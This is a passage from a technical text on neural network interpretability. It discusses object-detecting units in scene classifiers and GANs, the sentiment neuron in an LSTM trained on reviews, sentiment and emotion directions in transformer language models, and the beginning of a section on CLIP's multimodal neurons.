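This is expected if the network forms a category because it helps predict the targets. Walls are common, but knowing that a photograph contains a wall does little to distinguish a bedroom from an office. Frequency and usefulness overlap as explanations, however, because an object has to be fairly common to be useful in many kinds of scene. The correlations also do not hold one factor fixed while varying the other. A more direct test would keep the same photographs but change the scene labels so that different objects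 became useful.

The comparison with the object network is close to such a test, but the two networks were trained on different photographs as well as different labels. In the object network, 15 of the 256 pool5 units responded to dogs, and several more responded to dogs' bodies and legs. ImageNet has many animal classes, including many breeds of dog, so these units detect something close to what the network was trained to name.

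### Measuring overlap with the object

Crowd workers are slow, and they describe the same unit in different words. Bau and colleagues replaced them with an automatic method called network dissection. They applied it to the classifier VGG-16, which is deeper than AlexNet and has 512 units in its last convolutional layer.

For each unit, they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at exactly 1% of all positions across all test images. A second network, trained to outline things in photographs, marked where each of 1,825 concepts appeared. The agreement between unit u and concept c is then

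IoU(u, c) = P(u is active and c is present) / P(u is active or c is present)

where both probabilities are taken over every position in every image. Each unit receives the label of the concept with the highest IoU. Because the best of 1,825 labels will usually match to some degree by luck, Bau and colleagues counted a unit only if its IoU reached 4%.

By that count, the last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The layer two steps earlier matched only 28 object classes but slightly more parts. Several units often matched the same concept, as with the lamps in AlexNet.

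The 4% cut-off is stricter than it sounds, because the formula limits the IoU of even a perfect unit. Every unit is active over 1% of the total area. If a concept covers 0.2% of the area, a unit that covers all of it is also active over another 0.8%, so its IoU cannot exceed 0.2/1, or 20%. If a concept covers 10% of the area, the unit can cover at most a tenth of it, so its IoU cannot exceed 1/10, or 10%. A concept that covers less than 0.04% or more than 25% of the area cannot reach the cut-off.

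Unit 150, the airplane unit, had an IoU of 9.0%. If airplanes covered 0.2% of the area, the unit would have been active over about half of the airplane pixels, but 90% of its active area would have been elsewhere. Errors in the outlining network may explain some of that mismatch, since its outlines of objects had an average IoU of only 23.4% with reference outlines.

Bau and colleagues therefore tested the unit without relying on outlines. They used ImageNet photographs, none of which were in the scene network's training data, and classified a photograph as an airplane if unit 150's activation rose above 23.4 anywhere in it. This rule separated airliners and warplanes from ImageNet's other classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of airplanes the rule accepts and the share of other images it rejects, so guessing would score 50%.

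The ImageNet test also reduces the concern that the unit might respond to runways rather than airplanes. ImageNet was built around objects, not scenes, so its photographs lack some of the cues that accompanied airplanes in training. Some concern remains because photographs of airliners still often show tarmac or sky.

### Removing units from the classifier

Bau and colleagues then tested whether the classifier uses such units. They forced one unit at a time to zero, without retraining, and measured how well the network could still distinguish each kind of scene from all the others. The four units that mattered most for ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees.

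| Units removed from the last convolutional layer | Accuracy for ski resorts (guessing: 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 scenes (guessing: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Without 20 of its 512 units, the network could barely recognise a ski resort, but it recognised other scenes almost as well as before. With only those 20 units left, it still recognised ski resorts fairly well. On average across all 365 scenes, removing the 20 most important units for a scene lowered accuracy for that scene to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points.

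Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training images and measured the damage from removing them on different images, so the units didn't just look important by chance. But they selected the units by that damage and looked at their labels afterwards. The experiment therefore shows that the network's recognition of ski resorts depends on a small group of units, some of which match snow, but not that the snow unit matters *because* it responds to snow. The unit could also respond to another feature of ski slopes, such as large white areas crossed by thin dark lines.

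A further experiment supports the labels. Bau and colleagues changed a photograph of a ski resort, too slightly for people to notice, so that the network classified it as a bedroom. The activations of the snow, mountain, house and tree units fell, and those of units matching beds, people's heads and sofas rose. Across 1,000 images altered in this way, the units that changed most were those important for the original scene and for the scene the network wrongly chose.

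### Units in a network that makes pictures

Object detectors might emerge only because the 365 scene labels carry human knowledge, such as the division of the world into ski resorts and bedrooms. Bau and colleagues tested this with a generative adversarial network (GAN). In their GAN, one network learns to turn 512 random numbers into an image, and its training signal comes from a second network that learns to tell generated images from real photographs. Neither network receives labels, although people chose the training photographs, all of which showed kitchens.

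Bau and colleagues compared the GAN's units with the objects in the pictures it generated. Units in a middle layer matched best, whereas in the classifier the units that matched objects were mainly at the end. The middle layer had 19 units that matched objects, 41 that matched parts of objects, one that matched a material and six that matched colours. Many of the available "parts" were the top, bottom, left or right half of an object, so the 41 units need not correspond to named parts.

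These units in the generator may help cause an oven to appear in the picture, and Bau and colleagues could test this directly. Calling the units detectors would be misleading, because they are active before the picture exists and so cannot be responding to an oven in it.

In a second GAN, trained on photographs of churches, Bau and colleagues chose the 20 units with the highest IoU for trees. Setting these to zero removed 53.3% of the tree pixels across 10,000 generated pictures. Buildings stayed the same, and their walls and windows appeared where trees had blocked them. This is better evidence that the labels are right than the ski-resort experiment, because here the researchers chose units by their labels and removing them had the expected effect, whereas in the ski-resort experiment they chose units by their effect.

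Bau and colleagues could also add doors to a picture by forcing 20 door units to high values at one place in it. A door usually appeared if the place was on a building, and its size and style suited the building. In the sky or on a tree, the same values almost never produced a door. So the door units influence the result, but later layers combine them with information about the surroundings.

The tree experiment also left almost half of the tree pixels in place, so other units must contribute to trees. A single unit accounts for an object even less completely. Unit 314 in the kitchen GAN matched windows, and its activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window. Yet the GAN often produced large windows without activating it at all.

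### The butterfly unit

Researchers disagree about whether incomplete units of this kind should be called "detectors". In *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019) used several measures of selectivity on the same units in AlexNet, trained on ImageNet's object classes. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020), a longer study from the same group, extended the comparison to scene networks and concluded that such networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

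Their best-known example is unit 1199 in a layer called fc6. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 showed monarch butterflies. This 98% precision makes it an excellent monarch detector by the standard of Zhou and colleagues, but those 59 images are only about 5% of the 1,241 monarch images in the set.

The 5% figure is weaker evidence against the unit than it looks. Sixty images can contain at most 60 of the 1,241 monarchs, so no unit could have a recall above 4.8% at that threshold. A lower threshold would catch more butterflies, but also more of everything else. The activations of the remaining butterflies are stronger evidence. They were spread over the unit's whole range, and the most common value was zero. 72 recognisable monarchs did not activate the unit at all, so no threshold can recover them.

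Unit 1199 shows that a unit can pass the 60-image test and still fail to respond to many members of its category. Its own category, "monarch", is one of ImageNet's labels rather than an unnamed category, but a unit that detects lamps in a scene network could pass the test and have the same problem.

Gale and colleagues also showed 333 people artificial pictures, each generated to activate a unit as strongly as possible. People agreed on an object they could see for over 50% of AlexNet's output units, which stand for the named classes, but for fewer than 5% of the units in its last convolutional layer and in fc6. In the scene network, workers had found objects in 141 of the 256 pool5 units (55%). The networks differ, but a gap this large suggests that the number of "object detectors" depends a good deal on how one looks for them.

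### Rare objects and false alarms

In the scene networks, Gale and colleagues again found that units earlier work had labelled as bus detectors missed many buses and produced many false alarms. Only about 300 of the 100,000 test images showed a bus, so even a unit that rarely responded to other images could produce many false alarms.

Gale and colleagues report false alarms as a share of the images above the threshold, which is 100% minus precision. "False-alarm rate" more commonly means the share of images *without* a bus that exceed the threshold. Suppose a unit responds to 80% of the images with buses and 1% of those without. The table shows how this unit would perform in three collections of 100,000 images.

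| Images with a bus | Buses found | Other images above the threshold | Share of responses that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 240 | 997 | 81% |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 900 | 10% |
| 50,000 | 40,000 | 500 | 1% |

The unit behaves identically in all three collections, but it looks terrible or nearly perfect depending on how many buses each one contains.

Airliners and warplanes make up two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If unit 150, the airplane unit, is right about 85.6% of airplanes and 85.6% of everything else, then in 50,000 images with 50 per class it would find 86 of the 100 airplanes and raise about 7,200 false alarms. Its precision would be only about 1%, although its balanced accuracy would be 85.6%. A reader therefore needs the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the number of airplanes to interpret either figure.

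*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* proposes that a unit should count as a detector only if, at some threshold, it responds to more than half of the category and most of its responses are right. Gale and colleagues accept that one could defend a lower standard, and that the choice is partly about terminology. But the requirement that most responses be right is very strict for rare objects. If 300 of 100,000 images show buses, a unit that responds to 80% of the buses must respond to fewer than 0.25% of the other images. If 50,000 show buses, the same unit could respond to almost 80% of the other images and still meet the requirement.

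A unit can fail this standard and still be very useful to the network. For the unit in the table, a strong response multiplies the odds of a bus by 80. If 0.3% of images contain a bus, this raises the probability to 19%. That is too low to conclude that the image contains a bus, but a later layer can combine this unit's response with those of units that respond to roads or wheels.

### Does the network need its selective units?

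Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, questioned selective units for a different reason. They defined the class selectivity of a unit as

(μ<sub>max</sub> − μ<sub>rest</sub>) / (μ<sub>max</sub> + μ<sub>rest</sub>)

where μ<sub>max</sub> is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most and μ<sub>rest</sub> is its average on all other classes. The score is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. They then removed units one at a time and compared each unit's selectivity with the damage to the network's overall performance.

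In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the harm done by removing it was only 0.095. In a convolutional network for small photographs it was −0.428, so removing more selective units did less harm. Almost all of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. In a network trained on ImageNet, removing selective units did no more harm than removing others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that concentrating on highly selective units may mislead researchers about how networks work.

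Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy doesn't show most of the damage from removing a unit. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, removing one unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. With 365 classes, a 23-point drop in one class lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

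Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing selective units does no more damage to overall accuracy than removing other units. But when they looked at the class that each removal harmed most, removing more selective units did more harm. Some class will always have the worst result, even if the removed unit does nothing useful, so this finding needs a comparison. When they removed random directions from the same layer, the damage to single classes was smaller than when they removed units.

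They trained a simple classifier to predict, from each unit's IoU with a long list of visual concepts, which of the 365 scenes would lose the most recognition accuracy when the unit was removed. Tested on units from two networks it had not seen, the classifier was right 38.7% of the time. Knowing which object a unit matches therefore reveals a good deal about what the unit does for the network, even though the network was never trained to name that object.

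The measure of class selectivity is doubtful. Suppose a unit in a network with 1,000 classes has an average activation of 10 for each of 50 classes and 0 for the rest. Its average over the other 999 classes is then about 0.49, so it scores 0.91 even though it responds equally to 50 classes. Gale and colleagues found real examples, including a unit that scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws. They also point out that a unit that responds to only one image gets a perfect score of 1. They think this may help explain why Morcos and colleagues found highly selective units to be unimportant.

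Morcos and colleagues give another reason not to apply their result to the airplane unit. They measured selectivity only for the classes the network was trained to name, and they say their conclusions may not carry over to units that respond to other features of the images.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, note that removing a unit can have little effect if other units carry the same information. Removing one of the six lamp units that Zhou and colleagues found in 2014 could therefore understate that unit's importance. Removing units from a trained network also cannot show whether the network had to learn selective units.

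Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the loss that penalised class selectivity during training. They report in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) that networks did not need class selectivity to perform well, and that it sometimes made them worse. However, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selective units do matter for learning in the first passes through the training data.

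A network without selective units may still store the categories as directions, as the linear theory of Saxe and colleagues would suggest. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues trained a network while switching off a random half of the units in one layer at every step, a technique called dropout. The trained network had far fewer units in that layer that matched a concept, and removing a single unit reduced accuracy on any one class much less. Overall accuracy fell by only 2%. Dropout makes any single unit unreliable, so it is not surprising that the network spread information across units. Whether a scene classifier has an airplane unit therefore depends partly on training details unrelated to airplanes.

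### What ablation can and cannot settle

Ablation can show that a weakly selective unit matters to the network. If removing the bed unit lowers accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points, the network uses whatever information that unit carries, even if many beds don't activate it.

Gale and colleagues accept the ablation results but deny that they show the units are object detectors. They think unit 1199 responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other classes. Removing such a unit would lower accuracy on the class in which its feature is most common, as Zhou and colleagues found, but that drop would not show that the unit represents the class.

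I think this answer is correct, because the damage to bedroom recognition would look the same if the bed unit responded to pillows or to large rumpled surfaces. But most of the finding still holds. The unit responds to a feature that goes with beds, no label named that feature, and the network uses it to recognise bedrooms. It is still uncertain how closely the feature matches what people mean by "bed". Photographs of beds outside bedrooms and of bedrooms without beds would help to settle that.

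### Recent attempts to label units

Researchers still label units in scene networks, and with newer methods they also report how units respond to concepts other than the intended one. In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025) took a network already trained on other images and trained it further on ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens, streets and skyscrapers. They then tried to label the 64 units of one late layer.

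For each unit, they collected the test images that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum and those that activated it to at most 20%. A program searched a hierarchy of concepts drawn from Wikipedia for a description that fitted the strongly activating images but not the others. To check a label such as "crosswalk", they downloaded new pictures of crosswalks from Google Images. They confirmed the label if at least 80% of these pictures activated the unit.

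This check measures something close to recall, which the 60-image test did not measure. Of the 64 units, 32 passed, compared with 19 in an earlier study of a different network and dataset. In a further test on held-out pictures, 29 of the 32 responded significantly more strongly to pictures of their own concept than to pictures collected for other labels.

The responses to those other pictures show how much the units differ:

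| Label | Pictures of the concept that activate the unit | Other pictures that activate it |
|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | 95% | 23% |
| Dishwasher | 80% | 26% |
| Skyscraper (unit 43) | 100% | 67% |
| Cars (unit 28) | 95% | 73% |
| Fence | 100% | 79% |

The crosswalk unit separates crosswalks from other things fairly well. The fence unit responds to every fence, but also to most pictures of anything else. Of the 32 units, 19 respond to more than half of the pictures that don't show their object. Finding that a unit responds significantly differently to two groups of pictures is therefore a much weaker result than finding a detector in the sense Gale and colleagues proposed.

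Some of the 32 labels also name categories that the network was trained to recognize. Six units have the label "snowy mountain" and two have "skyscraper", both of which were among the ten scenes that the network learned to name. If its earlier training used ImageNet, as is usual for this architecture, then "dishwasher" and "toilet tissue" had once been targets too. "Crosswalk" is a better candidate for an unnamed category, because it is neither one of the ten scenes nor an ImageNet class.

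## The sentiment unit in a model trained to predict the next character

People chose the labels for the scene classifiers, but a language model gets its targets from the text itself. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network to predict the next character in product reviews and found a unit that separates positive reviews from negative ones.

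The network never received the star ratings, but the reviews are full of words that express sentiment, so this is one of the milder cases of a category missing from the training signal.

### A month of Amazon reviews

The training text consisted of 82 million Amazon reviews, or about 38 billion bytes. In ordinary English text, a byte is one letter, space or punctuation mark. The network was a long short-term memory network (LSTM) with a single layer of 4,096 units. An LSTM reads text one step at a time and keeps a value in each unit, which it updates at every step:

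c<sub>t</sub> = f<sub>t</sub> c<sub>t−1</sub> + i<sub>t</sub> g<sub>t</sub>

Here c<sub>t−1</sub> is the unit's old value, and g<sub>t</sub> is a new value that depends on the latest character and on the state of the whole network. The gates f<sub>t</sub> and i<sub>t</sub> are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old value the unit keeps and how much of the new value it adds. If f<sub>t</sub> stays near 1 and i<sub>t</sub> near 0, the unit can hold almost the same value over hundreds of characters. Radford and colleagues used a variant called the multiplicative LSTM because it learned faster in their trials. In this variant, each character can change how the old state affects the new one.

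The model trained for a month on four graphics processors and went through the reviews once. Its final loss was 1.12 bits per byte, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 46% for the correct next character.

### How a classifier exposed the unit

Radford and colleagues wanted activations useful for classifying sentiment. They ran labelled texts through the trained network, recorded the 4,096 values at the end of each text, and trained a linear classifier, or linear probe, on them. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of single sentences from film reviews, the probe reached 91.8% accuracy, compared with 90.2% for the previous best system, which combined 30 models. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), a post about the same work, 11 labelled examples were enough for the probe to match an earlier network trained on 6,920.

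The classifier worked best with so few examples when its loss included an L1 penalty, λ(|w<sub>1</sub>| + |w<sub>2</sub>| + …), on the weights w it gives the units. This penalty pushes many of the weights to zero, as it does with activations in a sparse autoencoder. OpenAI noticed that the classifier used surprisingly few units and one of them predicted sentiment almost by itself.

The researchers then tested that unit alone on IMDB, a set of full-length film reviews. The distribution of its final values had two peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative reviews. A single cut-off between the peaks classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, while a classifier using all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. Radford and colleagues concluded that this one unit held almost everything the network retained about sentiment.

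The L1 penalty, however, favours this kind of answer. Suppose one unit carries the sentiment signal at full strength and ten others carry it at a third of that strength. A weight of 1 on the strong unit has the same effect as a weight of 0.3 on each of the weaker ones, but the second option's penalty is three times as large. Training will therefore put the weight on the strong unit even if the others contain the same information.

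The IMDB score also doesn't show whether the unit tracks anything more than positive and negative words. A conventional classifier trained on labelled reviews, using only words and phrases of up to three words, scored 91.87% on the same test. The way the unit's value changes during a sentence is more informative. In one of OpenAI's examples, a reviewer complains that most of something "got lost in the film". The unit's value fell after "lost" and fell further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" is not itself negative.

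### Fixing the unit while the network writes

A network that predicts the next character can write text by repeatedly picking a character according to its predicted probabilities and taking that character as its next input. Radford and colleagues fixed the sentiment unit at +1 or −1 while the network wrote. At +1 it produced reviews with lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it wrote about broken products and wasted money.

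Reviews generated with the unit set to −1 sometimes contained positive sentences. Radford and colleagues thought this might be because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. They printed random samples but did not count how many had the intended sentiment, and they did not test other units in the same way. Still, the samples are strong evidence that the unit affects what the network writes. In 2019, *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* used the method to control the sentiment of fake reviews.

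### Why the unit might have formed

Radford and colleagues called it an open question why the network represented sentiment so neatly. They offered two suggestions and tested neither.

One possible explanation is that sentiment helps to predict the rest of a review. Suppose a review has reached "The quality is", and the next word will be either "great" or "terrible". If there are five positive reviews for every negative one, a model that didn't use the earlier text would give "terrible" a probability of 1/6, and its loss would be 2.6 bits if that word came next. A model that used earlier complaints in the review might give it 90%, for a loss of 0.15 bits. The difference is more than the network's average loss on two characters. Sentiment also helps to predict what the reviewer will say about the delivery, the price or whether to buy the product. Many prediction targets therefore vary together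 between positive and negative reviews, and in the theory of Saxe and colleagues, this is what makes a group become a category.

A replication by the chip maker NVIDIA provides some indirect evidence. Puri, Kirby and colleagues (2018) trained the same design on the same reviews in *Large Scale Language Modeling*, using up to 128 processors to cut the time from a month to a few hours. Some settings trained the network badly, so its final loss varied widely between runs. The table gives six of these runs, each covering the reviews once.

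| Loss on the next character (bits) | Sentiment accuracy, Stanford sentences | Sentiment accuracy, IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| 1.110 | 89.0% | 92.1% |
| 1.162 | 89.0% | 90.1% |
| 1.218 | 87.1% | 87.9% |
| 1.254 | 85.1% | 86.4% |
| 1.380 | 75.2% | 74.8% |
| 1.476 | 65.4% | 67.3% |

The networks that predicted characters better also represented sentiment better, although none of them was trained on sentiment labels. A badly trained network is probably worse at representing ordinary words too, so this correlation does not prove that tracking sentiment lowered the loss. The sentiment scores come from classifiers that used all the units, so they cannot show when the single sentiment unit formed.

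The other suggestion is that sentiment ended up in one unit because of the LSTM's gates. The linear theory of Saxe and colleagues gives no reason to expect a single unit rather than a direction, but the gates might make one more likely, because they act on each unit separately. If the network stores sentiment in one unit, only that unit's gates have to preserve it from sentence to sentence, rather than the gates of, say, a hundred units together.

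Radford and colleagues also saw a precedent in work by Karpathy and colleagues, who had found LSTM units that tracked the position within a line or whether the text was inside a quotation. These, too, are facts a network has to hold for many characters to predict what comes next.

### What product reviews did not teach it

If prediction creates the categories, the training text should limit which ones form. The network's weaknesses are consistent with this. Radford and colleagues tested its activations on 598,000 Yelp reviews of businesses. Accuracy almost stopped improving after about ten labelled examples and reached 95.22% with the whole dataset. A linear classifier that used the 500,000 most common words and short phrases did slightly better, at 95.64%.

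Ten examples are enough to find a strong sentiment unit and learn whether its high or low values mean positive sentiment. More examples help only if the network has other features the classifier can use. Radford and colleagues suggest that the network lacked concepts such as hospitality, location and atmosphere, which matter for restaurants but hardly come up in reviews of products such as hammocks and phone cords. They also blame the network's tendency to focus on the last few sentences of a long text.

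The network did even worse on image descriptions such as "A sea turtle is hunting for fish". When it rated how closely two such sentences were related, its scores correlated with people's judgements at 0.79, compared with 0.87 for a system built for sentence structure. It also had no clear advantage in telling subjective sentences from objective ones. So the network's ability to detect sentiment did not come from a good general understanding of English.

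### Deleting the unit from the classifier

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, trained the network again and found another strongly predictive unit. Its values had the opposite sign, as they did in NVIDIA's replication, so positive reviews produced low values. The sign does not matter, because flipping it and reversing the weights around the unit gives a network that behaves identically. Finding the unit again is important because a single network could have formed it by accident.

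Donnelly and Roegiest then went back to the network that Radford and colleagues had released and trained classifiers on three sets of units:

| Units available to the classifier | Stanford sentences | Rotten Tomatoes sentences | Product reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| The sentiment unit only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

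Without the sentiment unit, accuracy fell by only half a point on IMDB and rose slightly on the Stanford sentences. This refutes the claim that almost all the sentiment information is in one unit. The claim was based on the finding that adding the other 4,095 units raised the unit's score by only 0.58 points. But the gain would be just as small if those units held a second copy of the same information, as the deletion test suggests they do.

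Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on 100 randomly chosen units each, and most of them beat the sentiment unit. A random set of 100 has only a 2.4% chance of including that unit, so its presence cannot explain the result.

The sentiment unit can be unusual even though a hundred ordinary units together beat it, because weak signals add up quickly. Suppose that each unit's average value differs between positive and negative reviews by a quarter of its standard deviation. If the values follow a bell curve, a classifier using one such unit is right 55% of the time. If 100 such units vary independently, a classifier that adds them up is right 89% of the time. Real units carry overlapping information, so they would need somewhat stronger signals to reach that figure. However, Donnelly and Roegiest also report other single units that predicted sentiment comparably well, which is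 better evidence that the sentiment unit was not unique.

All of these experiments removed the unit only from the classifier's inputs, so the language model still contained it while reading every review. At each step, the gates and new values of all 4,096 units depend on the whole previous state, including the sentiment unit, so that unit may have supplied some of the information that the classifier later found in the others. The results show that a classifier can detect sentiment without using the unit's value, but they provide little evidence about whether the network could predict reviews without the unit.

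To test that, a researcher would have to hold the unit at a neutral value while the network reads and measure how much worse it predicts the next character, particularly in negative reviews. Neither team reports such a test. Radford and colleagues fixed the unit only while the network generated text, which is steering rather than ablation. The deletion experiments don't contradict their result, because this unit can still affect the generated text even if other units also carry sentiment.

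### One word at the end

Donnelly and Roegiest found a more practical weakness by adding one word to the end of each test text. Adding "Terrible" lowered accuracy from 91.4% to 48.0% on short product reviews and from 91.8% to 72.2% on the Stanford sentences. Adding "Wonderful" lowered accuracy on the Stanford sentences to 52.2%, about what guessing would give. One extra word hardly affected accuracy on the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten extra words lowered it to between 50% and 53%.

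The classifier in this test used the final values of all the units, so the weakness is not specific to the sentiment unit. When Donnelly and Roegiest averaged each unit's values over the whole text, an added word had almost no effect. But averaging was less accurate on unaltered short texts, reaching 88.0% on the Stanford sentences.

The result makes sense for a network trained only to predict what comes next. If a reviewer has just written "Terrible", the next words are likely to be negative no matter how the review began. Radford and colleagues described the unit as a running estimate of local sentiment. The category is therefore closer to whether the text is positive at this point than to whether the whole review is positive, though the two often match because reviewers tend to be consistent.

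### From a unit to a direction

Most language models since then have been transformers, which keep a separate list of activations for each token, called the residual stream, instead of compressing all the preceding text into a single state. Each layer adds its results to that list, and a mechanism called attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. The residual stream has no gates for individual units, so the argument for a single unit in an LSTM does not apply to it.

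Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a direction in the model's activations instead of a single unit. They filled in the template "I thought this movie was …" with 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives and compared the activations at the adjectives. They tried five methods of finding the direction, including a linear probe and the difference between the average positive and average negative activations. In GPT-2, a small model, the five directions each involved many units and had cosine similarities with one another between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means identical. Random directions had similarities below 0.03.

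Another test was whether the direction represents more than the usual sentiment of single words. In "Don't doubt it", the activation at "doubt" was on the negative side in the first layers and moved to the positive side in later ones. The sign changed in 78% to 100% of 27 examples with negations, depending on the method used to find the direction. A list of positive and negative words could not produce this change, so the change is evidence that the direction also reflects context. The LSTM unit's IMDB score could not provide this kind of evidence.

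### Removing the direction

Unlike Donnelly and Roegiest, Tigges and colleagues removed sentiment from the language model itself as it processed text. They gave Pythia-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion weights, sentences from the Stanford collection followed by "Review Sentiment:", and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to "positive" or "negative". They kept only sentences that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%.

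| What they removed | Where | Accuracy afterwards (guessing: 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Every token | over 99% |
| The sentiment direction | Every token | 62% |
| The sentiment direction | Commas only | 82% |
| All information that distinguishes one comma from another | Commas only | 81% |

Removing the sentiment direction everywhere lowered accuracy by 38 of the 50 percentage points above guessing, or 76%. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues reported in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024), the published version of the study, that accuracy on longer IMDB reviews fell from 100% to 57%. They also found the direction in other model families, including Gemma and Qwen.

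Although commas have no sentiment of their own, removing the sentiment direction only at commas did nearly half as much damage as removing it everywhere. Tigges and colleagues concluded that the model collects a phrase's sentiment at the comma that follows and uses it from there. The bottom row of the table supports this, because replacing each comma's whole representation with an average one did only one point more damage than removing only the sentiment direction there. Sentiment therefore seems to be nearly all the information at the commas that mattered for this task.

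In another experiment, the model read short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them, then predicted how one of them felt about an invitation. Changing the sentiment stored at the punctuation affected the prediction about as much as changing it at the phrases describing these feelings. With 22 tokens of irrelevant text after each phrase, the full stops had 15% more effect than the phrases. The value of the LSTM's sentiment unit also changed a lot at the ends of sentences, so the two kinds of network may handle sentiment in a similar way.

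The direction in these removal experiments came from distributed alignment search, which finds the direction for which swapping values between a positive and a negative text changes the model's answer most. Tigges and colleagues warn that this method can overfit and push activations outside their normal range. In a slightly smaller model, swapping values along the direction found by this method reversed the answer for 53.5% of pairs of review phrases, compared with 16.8% for a linear probe's direction and 0.6% for a random one.

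Two facts suggest that the method found a direction for sentiment rather than one for answering "positive" or "negative". The researchers fitted the direction on a template where the expected answers were words such as "great" and "terrible", and it still worked when the answers were "Positive" and "Negative". The direction also mattered at commas, long before the model had to answer. But the 76% applies to one carefully chosen direction, and given the gap between the methods, a direction from an ordinary probe might have given a much lower figure.

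### How much one direction captures

Tigges and colleagues suspected that their direction might be an average over several more specific kinds of sentiment. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examined this with 221 everyday events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation. For each event, GPT-4o wrote a good and a bad outcome in four tones, including formal and casual, and for four audiences, including specialists and children. This gave 3,536 texts, with sentiment and style varying for each event.

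In versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, Du and colleagues subtracted the activations for each bad outcome from those for the matching good one. The average difference had almost the same direction for new events as for the training events, with a cosine of at least 0.95, so these models also have a shared sentiment direction. But in a typical pair, that direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference.

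Removing the direction left 83% to 91% of the length. This is consistent with the large effect of ablation in Pythia, because two texts with opposite outcomes also differ in their wording, and those differences remain after the removal whether or not the model uses them to judge sentiment. The remainder also differed systematically between tones and between audiences, by more than it did when Du and colleagues shuffled the labels. In Llama, they used the part associated with tone to change the style of generated text. Blind comparisons favoured the intended tone 92.8% of the time, and 98.7% of the texts kept their intended sentiment.

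The tone result shows that a model can represent "positive and formal" partly with something other than a general "positive" direction. A single direction is still useful as a rough scale. For example, *Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts* used one in 2025 to score how positive or negative a sentence is, rather than only classify it.

### Emotions and sentiment

Researchers have also looked for finer categories than positive and negative. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) presents one set, 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, as a successor to the sentiment unit. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) asked in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* whether emotion directions explain how a model judges sentiment. They extracted directions for eight emotions, including joy, gratitude, anger and fear, from two small Qwen models.

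A probe given only the eight emotion scores classified tweets as positive or negative with 88.7% accuracy in the smaller model and 90.7% in the larger one. But when Khan and colleagues removed the emotion directions, accuracy fell by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than when they removed random directions. On the Stanford sentences, the extra drop was about 0.6 points in both models and was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

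These effects are tiny compared with the 38-point drop in accuracy in Pythia, but the experiments differ in ways that would shrink them. Khan and colleagues removed the directions in only one layer and only at the tweet's tokens. Earlier layers could have copied sentiment to other tokens, and later layers could have recovered it from what remained. They also made each removal the same size as the random one it was compared with, so they often had to leave part of the emotion signal in place. Their directions came from labelled emotions, whereas Tigges and colleagues chose their direction for its effect on the model's answers. Removing the emotion directions completely in every layer would show how much of the gap is due to the method.

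## Multimodal neurons in CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from pictures and their captions, whereas the sentiment models learned from text alone. The part of CLIP that processes pictures contains units, called multimodal neurons, that respond to the same subject in a photograph, a drawing or a written word. Captions contain many names, so it is harder to decide whether the training signal included names for these categories than it was for airplanes or sentiment.

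### How CLIP learns from captions

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million pictures from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text. CLIP's image encoder turns a picture into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and its text encoder, a transformer, turns a caption into a vector with the same number of entries. CLIP scales both vectors to length 1 and uses the cosine between them to measure how well the picture and the caption match.

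Each training step uses 32,768 pairs. CLIP computes the cosine of every picture with every caption in this batch, and training raises the cosines of the true pairs and lowers those of all other combinations. The loss for picture i is

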